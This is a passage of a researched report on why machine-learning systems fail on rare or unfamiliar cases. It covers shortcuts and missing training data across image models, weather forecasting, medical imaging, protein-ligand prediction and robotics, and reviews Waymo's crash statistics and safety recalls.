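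These exceptions make failures harder to forecast. A company with unlabelled images from a new city can measure how often two of its models agree on them. Where accuracy follows a line, agreement follows the same line, so the company can estimate accuracy without labels. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that a shortcut breaks this method. The points form a crescent, and the crescent for agreement lies above the one for accuracy, presumably because models that share a shortcut also make the same mistakes. The company would then overestimate how accurate its models are in the new city.

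Monin tried to predict failure from signals during training, such as the network's confidence over the previous 100 steps. On a balanced set of cases, this method correctly predicted whether a lasting gap would open within 200 steps 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On a different type of network, it was right only 58% of the time.

### What made CLIP robust

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions from the web. It classifies a picture by finding the description that fits it best. Most ImageNet models lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new test set, but CLIP lost about 6, and it also did unusually well on sketches and artworks. CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, so the reason for these results was unclear.

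*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, the kind of training images, the use of language in training, its use in testing, and the training objective. The paper measured robustness as accuracy above what an ImageNet model with the same ordinary score would achieve.

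To isolate the effect of language, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Language made no difference to robustness. They then took 15 million web images and used the captions only to look up class names, with no language model involved. This model performed much like CLIP. They concluded that more varied images were the main cause of CLIP's robustness, and that language helped indirectly by making it easy to use unlabelled images. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) likewise found that changing the data source can change robustness.

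That still left open whether varied photographs had taught CLIP to recognise objects in any style or its training data had contained plenty of sketches.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, started with a training set of about 200 million images. For each sketch in the test, they deleted every training image that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet did, 8.3 million in all, and retrained the model. Accuracy on sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary images would have scored about 14%, so CLIP seemed to have learned to generalise.

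A year later, part of the same team overturned that reading. The deletion had removed close matches to the test pictures but not sketches in general. A sketch of a dog might go while thousands of sketches of other animals stayed. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that a similarly pruned training set, filtered against six tests at once, still contained at least 11 million drawings, paintings and other renditions. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to build a training set of 57 million images that were almost all photographs. They also cleaned the test sets. The results on the cleaned tests were:

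| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million photographs swapped for renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The swap more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered it by less than one point on photographs. Because the total number of images stayed the same, the difference must come from their content. Sketches were therefore a less common part of CLIP's training distribution, at roughly 8% to 14% of the images, rather than out-of-distribution.

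Models trained only on photographs had about 40% of the rendition accuracy of models trained on the same number of random web images, and this ratio barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. When a training set also included sketches or other renditions, adding photographs reduced the number of renditions a model needed to reach a given accuracy.

Having similar images in the training data isn't always enough either. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* examined models that were trained further on several styles and then tested on a new one. Similarity between the test images and the original web data had only a limited effect there.

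### Rare concepts and rare facts

If renditions help, the next thing to know is how many it takes. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often individual concepts appeared in the training data of image-text models and compared the counts with accuracy. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples)

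Each tenfold increase in examples therefore adds the same number of points, b. If b were 8, going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 8 points and require 900 new pictures, while going from 100,000 to a million would also add 8 points but require 900,000. New examples raise accuracy most where a model has few, so finding rare cases helps more per picture than collecting data indiscriminately. The formula gives no value for concepts with no examples. Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main charts and reported separately that accuracy on them was much lower.

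Counting concepts is weaker evidence than swapping training images, because rare concepts may also be harder to identify, as an obscure species of bird is harder to identify than a dog. Some of the slope could come from that added difficulty.

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test on language models. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, they counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. One large model's accuracy rose from about 25% on questions with few such documents to over 55% on questions with many. They then deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model, which did worse on those questions. Letting a model look up documents while answering made it less dependent on how often a fact had appeared in training.

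A model can also get a fact wrong even when its training data repeats the fact many times. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people, each with a surname, birthplace, employer and other details. The training text described 10,000 of them, 50 times each. The researchers varied only the probability that a surname determined a detail such as the birthplace. As this link grew stronger, models became worse at recalling the details of people they had been trained on. Increasing the model size from 100 million to a billion adjustable numbers did not help. The problem here was misused data, since the training text contained the facts.

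Wang and colleagues had also trained the models to answer "I don't know" about strangers. The models gave this answer less often when the surname link was stronger.

The researchers looked for the same effect in OpenAI's GPT-5 and three other large language models by asking short factual questions. Using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data, they measured how often the subject of a question and the model's answer appeared in the same articles. When the two were closely associated, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently, even when it was wrong. In two of the models, methods for spotting false answers did barely better than chance on the most closely associated pairs. Wikipedia is only a rough proxy, and the researchers did not change the models' training, so these results support the controlled experiment but do not replicate it. They also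 fit Koopman's warning about overconfidence, since a strong shortcut can make a model confident in a wrong answer.

### Proofs that were in nobody's data

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that a model can do more than its training data contain. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). A month earlier, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (OpenAI, October 2026). The training data cannot have contained either proof, because neither existed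 yet.

Part of the explanation is that a proof can be checked. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). A system with such a checker can fail many times and keep only what works. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, 50,000 independent attempts have a 99.3% chance of including at least one success, whereas a car with the same success rate would crash almost every time.

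Checking intermediate steps helps even more. Suppose a proof has 100 steps and each attempt at a step is right one time in 100. The chance of getting the whole proof right in one attempt is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. With a check after every step, the system needs about 100 attempts per step, or 10,000 in total. Developers can also train a model on its own verified successes, which provide new examples where human ones are scarce.

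But a checker only rejects bad steps. It doesn't suggest good ones, and a search fails if good ones almost never come up. According to OpenAI, the proof of local smoothing existed a day before its Lean version, so a formal check of the finished argument can't have led the models to it. They must have been able to reject many of their own errors by reasoning. Claude also had human guidance. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

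A new theorem can also be built largely from familiar kinds of step, much as Zhou and colleagues' networks could add combinations of digits that had never appeared together in training. Models evidently can go far beyond their training examples when the parts are known, the rules for combining them are exact and there is time to try again. But reasoning can't supply an obscure person's birthplace if that fact was not in the model's training data and the model can't look it up.

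Perception has no equivalent of Lean, because no rule can determine from an image alone whether a dark shape on the road is a person. Lidar and a closer view are partial substitutes. Lidar can show that the shape is solid, and a closer view may make clear what it is. But a car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres every second, so each extra second of processing leaves less distance for braking. Slowing down gives the car more time, which is the closest it can come to another attempt.

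A self-driving car can check its predictions, but too late to avoid acting on a bad one. Three seconds after it forecasts a cyclist's path, its sensors have recorded where the cyclist went, which gives developers a steady supply of automatically labelled examples. Planning software can test a proposed path for collisions before the car moves, but it tests the path against the car's own picture of the road. If the perception system has classified a fallen rider as part of the road surface, a path over the rider will pass the test.

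### From a benchmark to a working system

Most of the image tests above score one picture at a time, so they don't show whether a detector's misses are independent or share a cause. The difference matters for a car, which sees a pedestrian in many frames in a row. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian ten frames in a row is one in ten billion. If the same cause, such as a yellow raincoat, produces a miss in every frame, the chance is one in ten.

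Another problem with public benchmarks is that models trained on the web may have already trained on the test data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested ready-made image-text models on their X-ray subset and similar ones, the reversal disappeared, but they warn against taking this as a sign of robustness because of that possible overlap. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen also criticises researchers for assuming that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in use.

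A company also can't learn from a benchmark how often its cars will meet a given condition or how serious a mistake there would be. But benchmarks are useful for finding causes, and a company can use the same method. To learn why a detector misses pedestrians in the rain, engineers could keep the size of the training set fixed, swap some dry-day images for rainy ones and retrain. If the detector then does much better on separate rainy recordings, the data were missing. If it barely improves, the engineers have reason to look for a learned shortcut, a labelling fault or a weakness in the sensors before paying to collect more rainy images.

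## Experiments in weather, medicine, chemistry and robotics

Weather researchers have run this kind of retraining experiment with tropical cyclones, and their results point clearly to missing data as the cause of failure. Experiments in medicine, chemistry and robotics point to other causes or fit more than one explanation.

### A weather model trained without strong storms

AI weather models learn from records of past weather. Most use ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere that combines observations with a physics-based model. One early model, FourCastNet, takes the current state of the atmosphere and predicts the state six hours later. It makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the next input.

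Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether FourCastNet could forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979–2015:

- the full data
- the data without any moment when a strong cyclone (roughly Category 3 to 5) was active anywhere in the tropics, which removed a quarter of the total
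- a set of the same reduced size that kept all the strong cyclones and left out other moments at random
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic

They trained five copies of the model on each version, with different random starting points, and tested all 25 copies on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

A cyclone is stronger when the air pressure at its centre is lower. In ERA5, Category 5 corresponds to a pressure below about 970 hectopascals. The models trained without strong cyclones had no tropical examples below 988, and their forecasts barely went below 980. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a storm that was already below 988, these models predicted that it would weaken. The models trained on the full data forecast the same storms fairly well, but predicted them to be somewhat weaker than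 they were.

The smaller amount of data can't be the cause, because models trained on the randomly reduced set did about as well as those trained on everything. Sun and colleagues also found that the forecasts violated the physical balance between wind and pressure near a storm's centre, but so did forecasts from the models trained on the full data, so this fault can't explain the difference.

The models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone paths, so their failure on strong cyclones could not be seen in ordinary scores.

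The reduced data still contained some very low pressures, because winter storms outside the tropics reach them too. A check on the range of each variable would therefore not have flagged a Category 5 cyclone's pressure as unusual. But the winter storms didn't help, because low pressure is closely linked to high wind in the tropics and much more loosely at higher latitudes.

Training on strong cyclones from another ocean did help. The models trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still forecast that all 13 test storms there would intensify, and they did about as well on 3 of them as models trained on the full data. They may have done worse on the other 10 because removing the western Pacific cyclones left them with only about half as many strong storms to learn from.

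A different kind of model, a rainfall generator, gave a more hopeful result. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods from training, including Hurricane Harvey. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports that for a typical withheld storm, 34% of the generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. But the developers had set the generator to produce a storm of the extreme type. FourCastNet had the harder task of predicting from the state of the atmosphere whether a storm would become extreme.

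If missing examples cause the failure, adding some should fix it. A physics-based model can supply them by simulating storms that have never happened. *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, a conference abstract from Hassanzadeh's group, reports that retraining an AI model on a few simulated extremes can be enough for it to forecast extremes it has not seen. A press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026) says as few as five can be enough. Neither source says how much the forecasts improved.

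### New records and average forecasts

Sun and colleagues created an unprecedented storm by deleting data, but real weather also breaks records every year. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The paper defined a record as a value beyond anything at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records in 2020, counting each grid cell and time separately.

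The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES across all weather. For record-breaking weather, HRES had smaller errors at almost all forecast lengths, and the AI models fell further short when records were broken by larger margins. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

Another possible explanation is that the AI models in this comparison each issue a single forecast, and developers usually train such models to minimise the squared error. The best forecast by that measure is the average of all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and tomorrow has a 30% chance of reaching 42°C and a 70% chance of reaching 37°C. The average is 38.5°C, so a model that has estimated both chances perfectly will forecast no record. If an evaluator looks only at days when a record fell, the forecast will always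 be 3.5°C too low. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so its forecasts aren't averages of this kind.

A fairer comparison uses *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were above every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics ensemble's figure to 9–16%, but the AI ensembles still had better overall scores for extremes. Against weather-station measurements, the AI lead was smaller. About half of the records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for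 the physics ensemble.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles and also found that they forecast heat and cold records better than the physics ensemble in most comparisons. Results for wind were mixed, especially ten days ahead. For heat far beyond the old record, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 61% better than the physics ensemble's over all cases. But on a related measure, they scored 18% worse in the 28 cases where such heat occurred, some of which may be neighbouring grid cells in the same heatwave. Much of WeatherNext 2's lead came from avoiding false alarms, because the physics ensemble predicted these extremes about eight times as often as they happened.

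The choice of reference data can change which model performs better. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 for 2022 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational data, but only 317,268 appeared in both. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of the comparison by Zhang and colleagues and found that the AI models beat HRES on temperature records when ERA5 was the reference for both, but lost to it when the reference was ECMWF's operational data. HRES had smaller errors in the strength of record winds with either reference.

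Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 peer-reviewed comparisons and concluded that physics-based models still do better than machine-learning models on record-breaking events. Their formal review excluded preprints, including both of these ensemble studies. For heat, the ensemble studies are better evidence because they compare the same kind of forecast from both types of model.

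Good forecasts of heat records are also consistent with the failure that Sun and colleagues found. The AI models train on data from the whole globe, and Van Velthoven and colleagues caution that a local record may resemble conditions in that data. For example, a temperature that breaks the record in London may be ordinary in Seville. Sun and colleagues had removed strong cyclones in every ocean from the training data, which left no similar storm to learn from.

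AI models can also fail on rare cases because the training data records them inaccurately, as forecasts of cyclone winds show. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues evaluated forecasts of 178 tropical cyclones in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026). The AI ensemble FGN, the research name for WeatherNext 2, forecast the storm's position better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms in 2025 for which the two could be compared. But FGN and another AI ensemble forecast peak winds that were too weak, except at the longest forecast lengths. The training data includes strong cyclones, but ERA5 understates their winds, so adding more cyclones from ERA5 would repeat the error. Further training on ECMWF's operational data, which has stronger winds, did not remove the bias.

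### Hospital signatures in medical images

A well-known medical example of a shortcut comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three US institutions. A network could identify which of the two largest collections an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the collection helped predict pneumonia, because about 34% of the images in one were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% in the other.

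Zech and colleagues measured how often a model ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. A model trained on both large collections did so 93% of the time on new images from the same two sources, but only 82% of the time on images from the third institution. Ranking patients by their hospital alone would have been right about 86% of the time on the first two sources.

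They then changed only the mix of patients. When both training hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the model did about as well at the third hospital as on test data from the training hospitals. When one had ten times the rate of the other, the model's score rose at the training hospitals but did not improve at the third. This matches Li's condition for switching to a shortcut, because a larger difference in disease rates makes the hospital a more reliable cue in training.

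DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in models for detecting COVID-19, in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. The images of infected and uninfected patients came from different collections. The models relied partly on features such as text markers at the edges of the images, and they did much worse at new hospitals.

Researchers are now asking whether larger models have the same weakness. A pathology foundation model is a general-purpose network trained on a large collection of tissue images. It turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. A hospital can then train a small classifier on those features to recognise a particular cancer.

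*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measures whether these features reflect the disease more than the hospital. For each image, the researchers found the 50 others with the most similar features. Their robustness index is the ratio of the number of these neighbours that share the image's cancer type to the number that share its hospital. For example, if 20 share the cancer type and 25 share the hospital, a simple version of the ratio is 0.8. Of the models they tested, only Virchow2 had an index above one, and all of them encoded the hospital to a large extent.

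The strength of the signature varies greatly between models. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used a different measure, which is higher when features group more by hospital. Scores ranged from 0.03 for the model KEEP to 0.69 for PLIP.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training of ten pathology models to make them more robust. Its test, PathoROB, covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, which differ in their tissue-staining methods, scanners, and surgical and laboratory practices.

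As in Li's model, an available shortcut does not by itself cause wrong answers. But specialist centres and general hospitals tend to receive different patients, so the hospital is probably often a useful cue in training. A low robustness index is therefore a warning, and a developer still has to test the finished classifier on hospitals left out of training.

### Unfamiliar molecules

Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on the surface of a protein. Chemists call a small molecule that binds this way a *ligand*, and they want to know exactly how it sits in the pocket. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shapes of the protein and the ligand together. They are trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures measured in laboratories.

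The archive holds many structures of the drug targets that researchers chose to study most, and few or none of others. A model can therefore do well on average by reproducing arrangements close to those in its training data.

The Runs N' Poses benchmark tests for this with structures released after the evaluated models' training cut-off. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues introduced it in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025). They found that accuracy fell as the structures became less similar to the training data, and concluded that the models had largely memorised how ligands sit in pockets. The benchmark contains 2,600 protein–ligand systems, according to *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026). Researchers can compare each system with the training data by protein sequence, ligand structure, or the benchmark's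 own similarity score. These measures can disagree, because a new ligand may bind to a well-studied protein.

Newer models still do badly on the least familiar cases. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026) reports results for 90 ligands with similarity scores below 20. Each model made 25 predictions per ligand. Such benchmarks typically count a prediction as successful if it places the ligand's atoms within about two ten-billionths of a metre of their measured positions.

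| Model | Success rate of the most confident prediction | Average success rate of all 25 predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 3 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| ESMFold2 | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Protenix | 21.1% | 21.8% |
| OpenDDE | 15.6% | 18.0% |

With only 90 ligands, each figure in the middle column has a margin of error of roughly eight or nine percentage points either way, so the order of the models is uncertain. Choosing a model's most confident prediction instead of a random one raised the success rate by less than one point on average, and lowered it for two models. A chemist working on an unfamiliar target therefore can't rely on the models' confidence to pick out the good predictions.

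The link between similarity and accuracy is weaker evidence about causes than the cyclone experiment, because the unfamiliar cases may be harder for other reasons, as with rare concepts in image models. Perhaps their ligands are larger or more flexible. Researchers could test this by removing the close relatives of some familiar ligands from the training data, retraining the model, and measuring how far accuracy on those ligands falls.

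The benchmark also becomes less useful as models train on newer data, which may include the answers. *BioEmu2* (2026) excludes a model called Boltz-2 from its comparison because that model has a later training cut-off.

### Robots in changed surroundings

Many recent robots use a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movement commands. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, then train it further on demonstrations in which a person guides the robot through a task.

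*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested such models in a simulator by changing seven aspects of familiar tasks: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. Modest changes to the viewpoint or starting position could lower the success rate from 95% to below 30%. Rewording the instruction made little difference, but only because the models largely ignored it. Presumably the scene alone was often enough to identify the task, so the models could use it as a shortcut.

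Training on demonstrations can itself contribute to this. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that further training on movement data can weaken a model's ability to follow language, and ways to prevent it, such as leaving the language part of the model unchanged.

Moving the camera changes which arm movement is correct for a given image position, whereas changing the wallpaper does not. After the camera moves, a cup in the centre of the image is in a different place relative to the robot, so a rule that links image position directly to arm movement becomes wrong. The image usually contains clues to the new viewpoint, such as the edge of the table, but a model trained with one fixed camera can learn its task without using them.

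Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, tried to stop robots from associating particular backgrounds with particular actions. They started with 200 recorded demonstrations and used a video-generating model to change the background and lighting but not the robot's movements. Training on a suitable mix of real and altered videos improved success in changed surroundings by more than 54%. The altered videos contained no new movements, so the robots had probably been relying on the scenery. Too much generated video made training less stable.

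Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how the variety and the number of real demonstrations each affect a robot's performance. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, they collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new surroundings improved roughly as a power law in the number of training environments and objects. Once each environment or object had enough demonstrations, adding more made little difference. In one afternoon, four people could collect enough varied data for robots to succeed about 90% of the time on two tasks in new places with new objects.

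Stulp and colleagues see the same pattern in larger models, which did better on unfamiliar tasks after training on data from more robots and laboratories. Those models were also trained on more data in total, so Lin and colleagues' experiment is better evidence that variety caused the improvement.

### One symptom, several causes

The table compares the four fields with driving. The last column gives the fault for which these experiments provide the strongest evidence, which may not be the most common fault in everyday use.

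| Field | What is scarce | What changes in use | Is there a physical simulator? | Main fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weather | Storms and heat beyond those of recent decades | The climate | Yes, good enough for daily forecasts | Absent data, and understated winds in the data for cyclones |
| Medicine | Images from many different hospitals | Scanners, laboratory methods, patients and disease rates | None that can stand in for a new hospital | Shortcut |
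| Chemistry | Measured structures of unfamiliar pockets and ligands | The proteins and molecules under study | Partly, but it is slow and approximate | Probably absent data |
| Robotics | Varied places, objects and viewpoints | Camera, lighting, layout and starting position | Yes, though cloth and liquids are harder to simulate | Shortcut caused by uniform data |
| Driving | Dangerous encounters | Cities, weather and road layouts | Yes for traffic, less reliably for sensors | Seldom isolated |

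Machine-learning systems in these fields show the same symptom as self-driving cars, in that they can perform well overall and still fail on rare or unfamiliar cases. A weather model can match its rivals on global scores but miss every Category 5 cyclone, and an X-ray model can do well on familiar hospitals but poorly on a new one. Developers in each field need tests chosen for the unfamiliar conditions they care about.

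The phrase is misleading when it suggests that these failures have a common remedy. Adding strong cyclones to the training data would help a weather model that was trained without any. But more X-rays from the same two hospitals would only make the link between hospital and pneumonia look more certain. The developer of an X-ray model needs images from other hospitals, or a training set in which pneumonia is equally common at both. A robot developer may only need to record the same ordinary task in more kitchens, without adding rare events or increasing the number of demonstrations.

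The fields also differ in how researchers can get new examples. Weather researchers can simulate unprecedented storms because their equations hold for those storms too. Chemists also know the underlying physics, but calculating how a large molecule will bind is often slow or inaccurate, so they depend on laboratory measurements. Medical researchers have no equation for how next year's patients will differ from this year's or how a laboratory will change its stains.

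Concept shift, in which the right answer for a given input changes, is largely absent from these experiments. The laws that govern storms and molecules stay the same, but hospitals can change how doctors record a diagnosis or when they order a test. This matters especially for models that use patient records, such as those that predict sepsis. Tests on stored images can't reveal changes made after the images were collected.

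## Field records from robotaxis and hospitals

Records of systems in everyday use can show how often each situation occurs and how much harm a system's errors cause, both of which experimenters have to assume. The records also cover changes that nobody planned to test, such as a road crew closing a lane or a hospital ordering blood tests earlier than it used to.

These records have no control group, however. Researchers can't send human drivers through the same traffic on the same days, so they have to compare robotaxis with people driving in other conditions. A failure that hurts no one may go unreported. The company or hospital that runs the system usually holds the data, so outsiders can check only what it releases.

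### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, and more detailed company figures cover the 220 million driven through March. EVwire reports Waymo's estimates of how many crashes its cars avoided compared with human drivers on the same roads. The middle columns of the table are calculated from those estimates and are approximate because the percentages are rounded.

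| Crash severity | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Crashes avoided | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 48 | 3 | 45 | 94% |
| Airbag deployed | 373 | 67 | 306 | 82% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 707 | 82% |

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. It reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes at 170 million miles, and by September 2026 it was claiming 95%, a figure cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). These small rises are weak evidence of improvement. One more serious crash by March would have lowered the 94% figure to 92%. Because that figure rests on only three crashes, it is consistent with a true reduction of about 82% to 99%, even if the human rate is exactly right. Fatal crashes are too rare for a useful comparison, since human drivers at the 2013 US rate would have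 had about three in 271 million miles.

The peer-reviewed evidence is older. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), written by Waymo staff, covers 56.7 million miles and divides crashes into eleven types. Waymo's cars improved most on human drivers in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes. They were not clearly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types.

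### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

The paper divides police-reported crashes by state estimates of miles driven, for the same kinds of vehicle, road and place as Waymo's service. Multiplying that rate by Waymo's mileage gives the number of crashes expected from human drivers. By a federal estimate, about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, an 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

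Koopman's objection that the average human-driven car is old applies to this benchmark too, and ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* suggests comparing robotaxis with new cars that have driver assistance. If such cars had half as many injury crashes as the benchmark, Waymo's reduction would be 64% instead of 82%. The advantage would disappear only if the benchmark rate were more than five times the rate for these newer cars, so the objection casts much more doubt on the size of the benefit than on its existence. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, whom ArenaEV quotes, considers Waymo's mileage sufficient for direct comparisons and finds the consistency across cities reassuring.

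Road type matters more for judging the recalls, because Waymo compares its crash rates with human benchmarks for surface streets, which exclude freeways. Good results on city streets can't show how its cars compare with human drivers on a freeway at night where a crew has closed two lanes.

Waymo can also decide where and when its cars drive. If it keeps them off roads that may flood, its crash rate may fall even though the software has learned nothing about floods. The human benchmark still includes people who drive into floodwater.

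Outsiders can check part of this work, because the crash reports come from NHTSA and Waymo offers files for reproducing its results, but the mileage figures come from the company. Waymo (2025) says it will update its methods as well as its data, so percentages from different releases may not be strictly comparable.

The federal crash reports don't allow the same comparison for Tesla. Its robotaxis began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the car who could intervene. The reports don't include crashes that the employee prevented, and they don't have to include mileage. Tesla also withheld the descriptions of the crashes from the public versions of its 2025 reports.

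### Waymo's recalls

A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must notify NHTSA and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its fleet, so for its robotaxis a recall usually means a software update. Its first, in February 2024, followed an incident in Phoenix in which two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026) lists others for collisions with telephone poles and with gates and chains. The more recent ones are:

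| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Collisions reported | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing | None | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded, faster roads | None | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final fix in development |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | None | Software update and operating changes |
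| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | None | No freeway driving, with a final fix in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | One | Software update |

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, attributes the school-bus fault to an interaction between two parts of the software. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a stopped bus as being in the way, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. Stopped school buses are common, and nothing in this explanation suggests a shortage of training examples.

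Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix, so it did not end the problem, though it may have reduced it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, compared with nearly twelve months afterward. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period.

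In the flood case, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable, but it slowed down and kept going. It needed to stop, although slowing is a sensible response to many uncertain situations.

The hand-signal recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car followed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Earlier in the year, Waymo had used police hand signals to illustrate how a model trained on images and text could help its cars interpret unusual scenes. In this incident, the car seems to have understood the signal but stopped obeying it once the officer was out of sight, so training on more pictures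 of hand signals might not fix the problem.

### Did the June freeway fix work?

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records 13 cases of Waymo cars entering freeway construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes to help its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

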